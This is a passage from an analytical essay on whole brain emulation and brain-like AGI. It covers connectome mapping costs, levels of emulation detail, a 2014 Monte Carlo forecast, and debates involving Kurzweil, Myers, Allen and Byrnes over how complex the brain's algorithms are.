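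The whole idea of machine intelligence may also be mistaken. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that mathematics can't adequately model a mind, a software copy of the brain will fail along with every other approach. Emulation might still work if the problem is narrower. For example, if intelligence requires a body, a program trained only on text would never become fully intelligent. An emulation would need a body too, real or simulated, but the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* (2022) that this is a minor obstacle. Anyone able to copy an entire brain could presumably also give it senses, a means of movement and some objects to interact with.

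### Shared tools and shared results

Copying the brain also depends directly on AI, because people can't map a human brain by hand. After software had traced the neurons in a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting its mistakes. At that rate, according to the memo, checking a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a million people working full time for about 150 years. Emulation is feasible only if AI does nearly all of this work.

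Brain mapping's dependence on AI is easy to exaggerate. Tracing neurons through images is a narrow task, and the image-recognition software that already exists would remain available if AGI were never reached. But mapping would go more slowly if AI stalled early, and some of the optimism about emulation assumes that AI will keep improving. Jerónimo Martins' *The Digital Mind*, a notice of Oliveira's book of that name, predicts that AI itself will one day make it possible to simulate complete brains, which would make emulation partly dependent on the technology it is supposed to replace.

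Research on brain emulation would in turn contribute to other AI. Bostrom expects that it would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced even a crude, distorted emulation of a human mind. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the research for this reason. According to the post, solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems would be bad, because partial progress would speed up ordinary AI without delivering an emulation.

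If that is right, it's difficult to imagine emulation succeeding long after everything else has failed. AI researchers would have had years of partial results from neuroscience without getting enough help from them. This could happen if the brain's intelligence depended on thousands of small details that work only in combination, but that is also when an emulation would be hardest to get right.

As a rough example of how these considerations combine, someone might think that if other AI fails, the cause has a 30% chance of being too little computing, a 50% chance of being missing algorithms and a 20% chance of being a flaw in the whole idea. They might give the brain route a 5% chance of working in the first case, 15% in the second and none in the third. The chance that the brain route works after other AI fails is then 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.09. If they also give other AI about a 60%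 chance of working, the total chance of AGI is about 0.64.

Those inputs are guesses, and the estimate depends mostly on the case where other AI fails because the right algorithms are missing. Someone who was certain of that cause, and who gave emulation a 50% chance of getting around it, would have good reason to call emulation a fallback. But all except one of the other considerations lower the estimate. The exception is that the collapse of other approaches might free money and talented people for brain research, though it might equally put investors off, as disappointments in AI have done before. I think 5% seems closer to the truth than 20%, and no estimate here comes close to the near-certainty that the fallback claim requires.

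### Is emulation a safer bet than other speculative ideas?

Mandelbaum challenges the reason for treating emulation as a special case. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom said that emulation has a well-defined goal, apparently reachable by extending current technology, whereas there is no clear measure of how far AI is from success. Emulation appeals to its supporters because it seems to replace a scientific mystery with a very large engineering project.

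Mandelbaum replies that the goal is well defined only if people know which properties of the brain to copy. The obvious candidate is the connectome, the brain's wiring diagram, but it omits the chemical signals that change how neurons behave. In *C. elegans*, these signals affect every neuron and synapse. Drugs can also make people sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing the wiring.

Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two main possibilities. Either consciousness depends on the brain's particular biology, so that software can't reproduce it, or the functions that matter operate below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below it. In the second case, an emulation team would need much more data and a much better understanding of the brain. If the team had to copy the brain molecule by molecule, he considers the project unfeasible even in the medium to long term. *Superintelligence Reading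 Group 3* notes that the physicist Richard Jones has also argued that emulation is infeasible because it would require simulation at the molecular level. Under either possibility, emulation would need a conceptual breakthrough, and it had looked more promising than other speculative routes because it seemed not to need one.

The best reply is that there are many options between a wiring diagram and a molecule-by-molecule copy. A model could represent a chemical signal as a concentration that raises or lowers a neuron's threshold, without tracking individual molecules. The extra data might be manageable too. The memo allows about 100 bits for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses and 1,000 bits for the other properties of each neuron, so synapses account for more than 99% of the total. Making every neuron's description a hundred times longer would increase the total by only about half.

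Collecting that information would be harder than storing it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reports that microscopists can stain tissue in successive rounds to identify up to about 20 molecular targets, but each round adds time and cost. The memo quotes Max Schons, who co-wrote the emulation survey, admitting that scientists might discover they need hundreds of such labels. They would also have to find out what each chemical does. So the reply shows that Mandelbaum's worst case isn't the only possibility, but not that emulation can do without new discoveries.

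Mandelbaum's second argument concerns motivation. He accepts that an emulation could be a form of artificial intelligence without preserving anyone's identity. But he suspects that part of wanting something is feeling a certain way. If emulations had no feelings, they might have no desires, and then they would be "giant calculators" that did nothing on their own and that nobody knew how to control.

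For AGI, this argument seems weaker than the first. When a hungry person reaches for a sandwich, neurons drive the muscles that move the arm. An emulation that reproduced the activity of those neurons, including the effects of hunger on them, would reach for the sandwich whether or not it felt hungry. An emulation that left those effects out might well sit idle, but it would be inaccurate, so the question is again how much detail an emulation needs.

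A modest form of Mandelbaum's main point therefore holds. Until someone establishes how much detail an emulation needs, nobody can say how far away emulation is, and this removes much of its supposed advantage over AI. AI has also changed a great deal since Sandberg and Bostrom compared the two.

### Has everything else failed?

When Oliveira wrote his essay in 2019, AI was narrow. He listed impressive systems for recognising faces, playing board games, translating text and analysing medical images, each built for its own kind of task, and noted that deep learning systems usually failed to apply what they had learned in one domain to an unrelated one. It was reasonable to wonder whether this line of research would ever lead to general intelligence.

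That description no longer fits the leading systems of 2026. A single language model can translate a contract, write and debug software, work through a mathematical proof and describe what is in a photograph. It can often pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's instructions. Whether this makes it AGI, or nearly AGI, remains disputed. One common criticism is that such a model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it doesn't keep learning from its work as an employee would. (An emulation with frozen synapses would have the same weakness.)

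Many experts have doubted that these systems will lead to AGI. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Landgrebe and Smith go further and deny that any approach will. The survey result gives only limited support to the fallback claim, because it concerns scaled-up versions of current approaches and predates the systems of 2026. Someone could agree with the majority and still expect AGI to come from language models combined with a new idea not based on the brain.

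Progress in other AI makes copying the brain matter less as a fallback. If the chance that other AI succeeds is 0.9 instead of 0.6, a brain route that works 20% of the time after other AI fails adds 0.02 to the total chance of reaching artificial general intelligence, and one that works 5% of the time adds 0.005. For a sceptic who puts the chance for other AI at 0.3, the brain route adds 0.14 or 0.035. So the people most pessimistic about other AI have the most reason to care about the fallback, but some of them, including Landgrebe and Smith, are pessimistic for reasons that would also rule out emulation.

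A smaller effect runs in the opposite direction. If AI stalled today, it would leave behind much better software for brain mapping and data analysis than if it had stalled in 2019. Copying the brain would therefore probably work somewhat better as a fallback now, although it is less likely to be needed.

### Would an emulation arrive in time?

The 2026 memo concludes that emulation will probably not arrive early enough to affect the transition to AGI. It quotes a rough estimate from Schons that the first convincing emulation of a mouse brain might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one might follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, which leaves little chance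 of emulation coming first. Even Schons's human emulation, as the author understands it, would have frozen synapses.

Emulating a brain would still take months after AGI arrived. Neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature, whoever or whatever is studying them. According to the memo, working out the rules of neurons would take 3 to 12 months, testing the method on mice 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain another 2 to 4 months. These steps mostly have to happen in order, so the total is 7 to 20 months, plus time lost to mistakes. By then, according to the memo, purpose-built AI would do almost any intellectual work far more cheaply than emulations could.

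This is a strong argument against counting on emulation to shape the arrival of AGI, but it is less relevant to the fallback claim, because the memo assumes that other AI succeeds and the fallback claim is about a world where it fails. In that world, emulation wouldn't have to arrive before other AI, and one that arrived in 2090 would still count as a success. The memo also acknowledges that spending on the scale of today's AI investment would make emulation arrive significantly sooner.

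At the memo's prices, eight hours of an emulated person's time would cost $160,000 to $640,000, although the emulation might run up to about five times faster than a living brain. The emulation would be AGI by the usual definition, but at first it would be far too expensive to replace an ordinary office worker. Cheaper computing could change that, unless other AI had failed because computing stayed too expensive.

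The memo does identify one situation in which emulation might be important, a global moratorium on developing more advanced AI. Other AI would then have "failed" because people stopped it. Existing AI tools could still trace neurons, computers would still work, and emulation researchers might have the decades they need. The author thinks such a moratorium is unlikely. It would also have to last a long time and exempt emulations, which governments worried about powerful digital minds might not want to do.

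## Copying a whole brain without understanding it

The case for emulation is strongest if engineers can copy a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom state this possibility as a hypothesis in their 2008 roadmap. They argue that a team emulating a brain needs a database of the relevant low-level facts about it and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. The team doesn't need to know why a particular patch of cortex is organized the way it is.

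Someone who copied a mechanical clock gear by gear would have a working clock, even if she didn't know what clocks are for. Sandberg and Bostrom give an example from the brain. Suppose synchronized rhythms of firing bind separate perceptions into a single concept, and these rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their connections. A correct model of the neurons and connections will then produce the rhythms too, even if its builders have never heard of this theory.

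They don't claim a team could work in complete ignorance. It would need theories to recognise which data are relevant, and some grasp of what the whole brain does to test the model. The clock copier, likewise, has to know that the number of teeth on a gear matters and the colour of the brass doesn't.

### The level below which detail stops mattering

The hypothesis depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A system has it if its large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on small-scale details, except through a few quantities that summarise them. Computers are designed to have it, so a programmer can run an old computer's software on a new machine by reproducing the old machine's bits and instructions and ignoring the currents in its wires. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, so nobody can predict the large swirls without modelling the small ones.

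Nobody knows for certain which of these the brain resembles. The roadmap cites an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so very small disturbances can grow. This is a reason not to average over groups of neurons, but a model might still be able to ignore most of what happens inside each one. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no suitable cut-off exists.

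They list eleven levels at which the cut-off might lie, adapting a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at the workshop. From level 4 onward, each level keeps what the previous one represents and adds to it.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information and how the mind processes it, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Populations of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
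| 4 | Spiking neurons and the changing state of their synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in separate compartments of each cell |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and how active each gene is |
| 8 | The states of protein complexes |
| 9 | The location of those complexes and the cell's internal geometry |
| 10 | Individual molecules and their random behaviour |
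| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The point neurons described earlier belong at level 4. Models near the top of the table require much more understanding and much less computing power than those near the bottom. A level 1 model would need the theory of intelligence that emulation is supposed to make unnecessary. A level 10 model would need little theory beyond physics and chemistry, but it would need measurements that nobody can make. Copying without understanding is therefore practical only if the cut-off lies in the middle.

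In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants put the detail needed between levels 4 and 6. Two hoped that simpler models would be enough, and two thought that early emulations might need details from levels 8 or 9. The poll is weak evidence, since the participants were a small group who had come to discuss how to emulate brains. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still considered the question unresolved and said that only experiments and modelling could settle it.

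The roadmap also ranks degrees of success. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as people do, but it isn't any particular person. An "individual" emulation also keeps most of one person's memories and skills. A generic emulation is enough for AGI, so a team could combine data from many brains.

### From a preserved brain to a running model

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli and colleagues, is the fullest account of progress so far. It is 175 pages long, has contributions from 41 experts, and covers five animals: the worm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human. It only briefly covers two large topics, neuromodulation (chemical signals that change how whole groups of neurons behave) and how synapses change.

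**Preserving and scanning.** This step destroys the brain. After death, a team fixes the tissue with chemicals to stop its structure decaying, cuts it into sections a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and photographs each section under an electron microscope. The images have to be extremely sharp because the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry spikes away from a neuron, are only about 50 nanometres across.

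Fixing preserves the brain's structure but not its activity, so anything stored only as ongoing firing would be lost. Sandberg and Bostrom expect this to cause little more than amnesia for the period just before the scan. They point out that people have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity temporarily stopped.

Researchers have scanned whole fruit fly and larval zebrafish brains in enough detail to see synapses. A mouse brain is far bigger. *The mind of a mouse*, a commentary in the journal *Cell*, lists the difficulties of staining nearly a cubic centimetre of tissue evenly and then slicing it without losing any. A lost section leaves a gap in every fibre that crossed it.

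Software traces the brain's wiring by following each neuron from one section of tissue to the next, and it makes two kinds of mistake. A split cuts a branch off its neuron, so the emulation would lose real connections. A merge joins two separate neurons, so the emulation would gain connections that never existed. People then have to find and correct these errors. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches.

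Costs have still fallen a long way. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, reconstructing the first *C. elegans* connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, while recent larval zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. The worm's 302 neurons therefore cost about $5 million in total, while a fruit fly's 140,000 would cost about $14 million at the zebrafish rate. Mammals cost more. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. By his count, researchers have completed the wiring diagrams of ten worms and two fruit flies, but no mammal.

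Copying a brain requires assigning properties to its cells and synapses. Electron microscopes produce grey images that show shapes but give little information about the receptors, ion channels and neurotransmitters that determine how a neuron responds to its inputs.

One shortcut is to study types of neuron instead of individual cells. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung describes how researchers would compile a "parts list" of neuron types, model each type, and assume that the model holds for every neuron of that type, much as engineers assume that all resistors behave alike. This would save an enormous amount of work. But experience changes neurons, and the shortcut will miss any change that affects how a cell behaves without showing up in the scan.

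Researchers also need recordings from living brains to fit and check their models. The best optical methods can record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons estimates that recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain properly would take 14 billion measurements a second, 700 times as many. Recording isn't necessarily easier in small animals. The best recordings of *C. elegans* cover about half its neurons for a few minutes, in worms that can't move.

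Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus have tried to connect brain structure with activity in a single larval zebrafish. They recorded 70,000 of its neurons while it performed tasks, then scanned its brain. If a model built from the scan predicted the recorded activity, that would be good evidence that scans contain enough information. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and proofreading was still under way when Schons wrote.

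Under the roadmap, a team can copy a brain without understanding how the whole brain works, but it must know the rules that the parts follow. Nobody can yet work out those rules from a scan, and this is the weakest part of the procedure. Sandberg and Bostrom listed the problem among their main uncertainties in 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues still call it unsolved, and they expect it to matter more for larger brains, because maps of large brains are becoming feasible much faster than complete recordings of their activity.

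Once a team has the map and the rules, a computer runs the model by applying the rules to every part, over and over. The computing power needed depends heavily on the level of detail. For mammal brains, Zanichelli and colleagues say that the main hardware limits are memory and how fast chips can exchange data.

**Adding a body and surroundings.** The roadmap cites evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within a few days. That is one reason an emulation needs a body. A simulated body would also need a simulated world around it.

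Like the brain, the spinal cord learns, so an emulated brain attached to a generic cord might spend months essentially paralysed while the two adapted to each other. Scanning the original cord would avoid this and add very little work, since the cord contains only about 13.5 million neurons. For AGI, the emulation does not need a perfect body, provided it gets varied input and can act on what it learns.

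The roadmap suggests testing the whole procedure by training an animal such as a snail, scanning its brain, and seeing whether the emulation remembers the training.

### What a map of the mouse would cost

The mouse is the obvious next target, and the estimates for mapping its brain have fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published a plan for a complete mouse connectome. According to Schons's summary, imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years, proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* says manual proofreading might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time.

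The images would fill about 500 petabytes, or half a billion gigabytes. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. If each pixel covers a cube 10 nanometres on a side, a cubic millimetre contains $10^{15}$ of them, so the brain contains $5 \times 10^{17}$. At one byte each, that is exactly 500 petabytes. (*The mind of a mouse* gives about twice that amount.)

Schons writes that projections like these once made brain emulation seem absurd to him. He now sees a path to a full mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, and credits three advances.

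The first is expansion microscopy, in which researchers infuse tissue with a polymer that swells, like the absorbent material in nappies. Ordinary light microscopes can't separate points closer than about 200 nanometres. If the tissue swells to 20 times its original width, points that were 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them. Researchers can also stain the expanded tissue to show particular molecules, which helps them assign properties to cells.

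The second is protein barcoding, which the non-profit E11 Bio is developing. Its scientists use genetic techniques to make each neuron produce a random combination of protein tags, which show up as colours under the microscope. If two pieces of fibre have the same colours, they probably belong to the same cell. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, describes E11 Bio's test with 18 tags. Each tag is either present or absent, so there are

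$$2^{18} = 262{,}144$$

possible combinations. With 70 million neurons in a mouse brain, about 270 would share each combination on average. That may be good enough, because a barcode mainly has to distinguish a fibre from others nearby. Payne hopes to reach millions or even billions of combinations.

The third advance is better automated tracing. Google Research's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, uses a neural network trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked. For each possible join between two fragments, the network scores how much the result looks like a real neuron. According to Schons, this cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

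These advances make a much cheaper map plausible, but $100 million looks optimistic. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 80 gives $88–263 million. Payne expects light microscopes to cut imaging costs to about a tenth, or $20–30 million. According to Payne, the Wellcome estimate also includes about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing neurons by computer, which more efficient software could cut to between a tenth and a hundredth, or $8–80 million. The total is about $116–373 million. Schons's own essay later puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions", with proofreading basically automated, and that of further ones in the tens of millions.

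Even the current cost per neuron is uncertain. Wellcome's proofreading estimate works out at $100–300 per neuron, but Schons reports $1,000 for rodents, which would bring the total to $70 billion. Making a complete map for $100 million would mean spending about $1.40 per neuron, including imaging.

The savings may not combine as neatly as calculated, either. PATHFINDER works on grey images, while expansion and barcoding produce coloured images of swollen tissue. Barcodes could replace much of PATHFINDER's work, but nobody has shown that they will across a whole brain. In December 2024 Payne planned to increase both the number of barcodes and the imaged volume roughly tenfold every year for five years, or about 100,000-fold in total. He acknowledged that much work remained, but he heads a project seeking partners, which gives him an incentive to be optimistic.

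Imaging speed is another problem. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes an advanced expansion method that took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that speed, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain. Much faster light microscopes exist, but their images aren't sharp enough yet, so engineers would have to combine them with better tissue preparation.

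The largest published map that combines mouse wiring and activity covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about a five-hundredth of the brain. It contains more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, according to Neuroscience News' *World’s Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue*. Proofreading was unfinished when Schons wrote. Thomas Macrina, who worked on the map and now runs a company that sells this kind of reconstruction, told Princeton University (2025) that the project had since made the methods much faster. The US National Institutes of Health launched a programme in 2023 that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. The five-year claim can therefore be right only if progress soon becomes much faster than the largest public programme has planned for.

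A finished map would still lack most of the information about how the neurons behave. Schons expects a convincing mouse *emulation* to cost $1 billion, ten times his most optimistic estimate for the map.

### Scaling up to a human

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and about 2,400 times the volume. Imaging costs scale with volume, while the cost of proofreading depends more on the number and complexity of neurons.

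At Wellcome's prices, proofreading a human brain would cost roughly $9–26 trillion, even if human neurons were no harder to check than mouse neurons. Schons multiplies his newer mouse estimates by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for each later one. That is an enormous sum for neuroscience, but AI already attracts hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the memo on emulation and the AI transition. A single successful map might also be enough for AGI, because people could copy the resulting software.

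The memo gives a lower figure for the imaging alone. Scanning a human brain with the faster light microscopes and the best tissue preparation would take about 16,000 microscope-years and cost on the order of $4 billion, but nobody has yet made that combination work on that scale. Existing electron microscopes would need about 190,000 microscope-years and cost on the order of $100 billion.

Data storage would be another difficulty. If a human brain required 2,400 times the mouse's 500 petabytes, it would need 1.2 zettabytes, or 1.2 billion terabytes. Google Research says that a human connectome could require up to a zettabyte, which is beyond what existing technology can handle. Payne says that storing one mouse brain's raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so a human brain's would cost trillions at the same price. A team would have to analyse the images as they came in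 and discard most of them. If it later discovered that the software had missed something important, it couldn't re-examine the discarded images.

Barcoding poses its own problem in humans because cells have to make the protein tags while they are alive. A team would need to alter neurons throughout a living person's brain. Researchers could avoid this by relying on automated tracing alone, but they would lose the advantage of barcodes.

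Schons calculates that for mapping a human brain to cost about $1 billion, the price would have to fall to $0.01 per neuron, a 10,000-fold drop from the $100 it costs now in small animals. From 1986 to 2024 the price fell about 165-fold, or halved roughly every five years. At that pace, a 10,000-fold drop would take nearly 70 years. The price will probably fall faster than that, because automated tracing has improved so much recently, but the $100 starting price is too low for human neurons.

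### A forecast from 2014

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate when all the necessary technologies would be ready. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts the results. In each of Sandberg's 100,000 runs, emulation arrives when the slowest requirement is met:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

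The model estimates the hardware date by randomly choosing a level of detail, centred on detailed electrophysiology and usually within about one level of it, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then extends past trends, which eventually level off, to find when computers become cheap enough. In the model, serious research on scanning starts at a random point within 30 years. Scanning then takes about a decade, give or take a decade, while the time for the neuroscience has a much wider spread of 30 years.

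Suppose that in one run the research starts in 2025, scanning takes 12 years, the neuroscience takes 35, and fast enough computers arrive in 2048. Scanning is ready in 2037, but emulation has to wait until the neuroscience is finished in 2060.

The median arrival date was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. These figures leave out the 20% of runs that failed because computers never became powerful enough. With those runs included, the chance of emulation by 2064 was about 40%. The model also assumed that the neuroscience was solvable. Sandberg warned that it largely combined his own guesses, and the results were sensitive to them. Using an older set of computing data moved the median to 2059 but raised the share of failed runs to 51%, while assuming steady exponential growth in computing moved the median to 2115.

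Twelve years later, the date still looks reasonable, but the model's account of what would cause delays looks less so. Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in only 8%. The 2025 survey concludes in its summary that the main barrier to better brain models is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. Sandberg also acknowledged that he left the cost of scanning out of the model. Schons's cost estimate for a first human brain map is a hundred times the largest computing budget Sandberg considered.

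Sandberg expected that if neuroscience is the slowest requirement, a breakthrough could come suddenly, perhaps after a long period when most people saw no progress. The decades without a working emulation could therefore mean that researchers are missing a few crucial rules, or that the brain has no usable cut-off between its levels.

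## Building a machine on the brain's own algorithms

The builders of brain-like AGI would have to work out the brain's methods, write them as software, and let the machine learn about the world for itself, roughly as a child does. The difficulty depends on how many methods the brain uses. A research group could plausibly find a handful of general principles, but if evolution gave the brain thousands of special-purpose tricks, finding them all might take longer than the alternative of scanning a brain.

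People who expect the brain to use only a handful of algorithms usually give two reasons. The cortex looks much the same everywhere, and the human genome seems too small to hold a complicated design.

### One circuit, repeated

The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of a mammal's brain. In humans it contains about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and people depend on it for language and planning. In 1957 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle pushed electrodes straight down through the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. The neurons along each path tended to respond to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin, and he called such a vertical group a column. In a 1978 essay he proposed that the whole neocortex repeats one basic circuit. On this view, visual and auditory cortex process their inputs in the same way, and their functions differ because those inputs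 come from different places.

Experiments on ferrets support the idea. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which developed neurons that responded to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. Once grown, the ferrets could use their auditory cortex to detect lights. But they saw poorly with it, and its neurons formed a less orderly pattern than those of ordinary visual cortex, so areas of cortex are flexible but not fully interchangeable.

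Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer and later founded the brain-research company Numenta, built a theory of intelligence on Mountcastle's proposal. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021) he argues that each of roughly 150,000 cortical columns learns models of whole objects. When a finger runs over a coffee cup, the column that receives signals from the fingertip registers each sensation and its location on the object, and after a few movements only a cup fits. Columns for the other fingers and the eyes also identify possible objects, and something like a vote among the columns settles the answer. Each column would need a coordinate system to do this. Neurons called grid cells track an animal's position in a room, but they are in an older brain region beside the hippocampus, and there is little evidence for an equivalent in every neocortical column.

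The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil proposes a smaller unit, a "pattern recogniser" of roughly 100 neurons. His book *How to Create a Mind* (2012) describes about 300 million of them stacked in a hierarchy. One responds to the crossbar of a letter A, one above it responds to the whole letter, and one higher still responds to the word "apple". Signals also travel downwards, so a reader who has seen the first four letters of the word expects the fifth.

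Anatomists have good reasons to be cautious about the idea that the cortex is uniform. In monkeys and humans, primary visual cortex has far more neurons under each square millimetre than other areas do, and motor cortex almost lacks one of the usual six layers. In their 2005 review of the evidence on columns, *The cortical column: a structure without a function*, Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams noted that some squirrel monkeys have columns that favour one eye or the other, while others lack them and seem to see just as well. Even a perfectly uniform cortex could still run many algorithms, just as the memory chips in a laptop look the same whether they hold a spreadsheet or a game.

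### The genome argument

Kurzweil's other reason is a calculation. The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, quotes it in order to attack it. The human genome has three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the whole comes to

$$\frac{3 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bits}}{8 \text{ bits per byte}} = 750 \text{ million bytes}$$

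Kurzweil puts the human genome at about 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, so he estimates that lossless compression would shrink it to 50 million bytes. He assigns half of that to the brain, leaving 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code at 25 bytes a line. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski reportedly agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain.

The compression step is doubtful as Kurzweil describes it, because most of the genome's repeats are imperfect copies and the best programs for compressing DNA shrink it by only about a fifth. But a different argument gives nearly the same number. Chris Rands and colleagues compared mammalian genomes in 2014 and estimated that natural selection preserves about 8.2% of the human genome. If the rest does nothing important, about 62 million bytes remain.

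Either figure is tiny compared with the information in the brain's wiring. At 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses, the allowance in the emulation memo discussed earlier, the wiring would take up about two million billion bytes, 85 million times Kurzweil's figure for the brain's share of the genome. The genome is therefore too small to list every connection. Genes can only provide general rules for growth and learning, and experience and chance have to determine the rest.

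Myers objects that the genome holds molecular tools and the switches that control them, not a blueprint, and that a brain takes shape only as billions of cells interact. His example is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that would account for about 12 bytes of Kurzweil's total. To understand what it does, a biologist has to know how it interacts with three other proteins, which researchers learned by experiment. Myers predicted that in 2020 computers would still be unable to give a complete description of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence. He was right, although by the end of that year DeepMind's AlphaFold had become very good at predicting proteins' shapes.

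Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to read the brain's design off the genome. Engineers would study the brain itself, and the genome showed only that the design was simpler than people supposed. He added that the brain is highly repetitive: the cerebellum, which helps with skills like catching a ball, repeats a module of four neuron types about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. (His 2012 book has 300 million.)

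Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, answered that the size of a seed doesn't limit the complexity of what grows from it if other processes keep adding information. Counting the transistors in an Intel processor doesn't show how much work went into Microsoft Word, and a perfect emulator of the processor doesn't include *Halo*. He granted that cortical neurons resemble one another but said that each is "as unique as a snowflake", so a sheet of identical copies wouldn't work.

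The Intel comparison is a weaker objection than it seems. Programmers wrote *Halo* and added it to the machine from outside. For a child, that outside source is largely experience, which a machine can have too. A brain-like AGI needn't know French before encountering it. Differences between neurons needn't come from the genome either. The units of an artificial network start out nearly interchangeable, with random weights, and training makes them different.

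Myers's argument about chemistry is stronger. A gene can have a large effect in a few dozen bytes because a living cell already contains the machinery to carry out the instruction. A programmer would have to write out whatever part of that machinery matters. So 25 million bytes may be a fair estimate of the brain's instructions as read by a cell, but we can infer little from it about the length of equivalent software.

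Short programs can be hard to find. A program of 25 million bytes has 200 million bits, so there are $2^{200{,}000{,}000}$ possible programs of that length. The equations of general relativity fit on a postcard, but Einstein needed about eight years to find them.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain-research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made this point in a 2011 article for *Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that people could get the software only by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought science would have to accelerate massively to understand the brain in detail by 2045, Kurzweil's date, and they expected a "complexity brake" instead.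 The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as writing that the more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so that understanding it gets harder as they learn more.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book he was criticising, since the article cited only an essay from 2001. His main answer was that the genome is too small to specify every circuit in the brain individually. If evolution had refined each one separately, as Allen and Greaves suggested, the design would need hundreds of trillions of bytes. He had also argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that models often get simpler at higher levels. For example, explaining a transistor takes difficult physics, but someone designing a circuit that multiplies numbers can mostly ignore that physics.

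This answers the claim that every circuit has its own design, but if a small set of rules is buried under enough variation, researchers could still take a century to find it. Progress since 2011 fits the complexity brake fairly well. Neuroscientists have recorded and mapped far more of the brain, but they still have no generally accepted theory of what the neocortex computes. AI has meanwhile advanced enormously through building from scratch, the last of Allen and Greaves's routes.

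### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has given one of the most detailed accounts of what a brain-like AGI would contain. His series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the neocortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia, and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume. Byrnes thinks it learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless to the animal at first, like those of a network with random weights, and become useful only through learning. Genes still fix its overall layout and its learning rules. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify most of what it does. It supplies reflexes, drives such as hunger, and the signals that mark things as good or bad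 for the rest of the brain to learn from.

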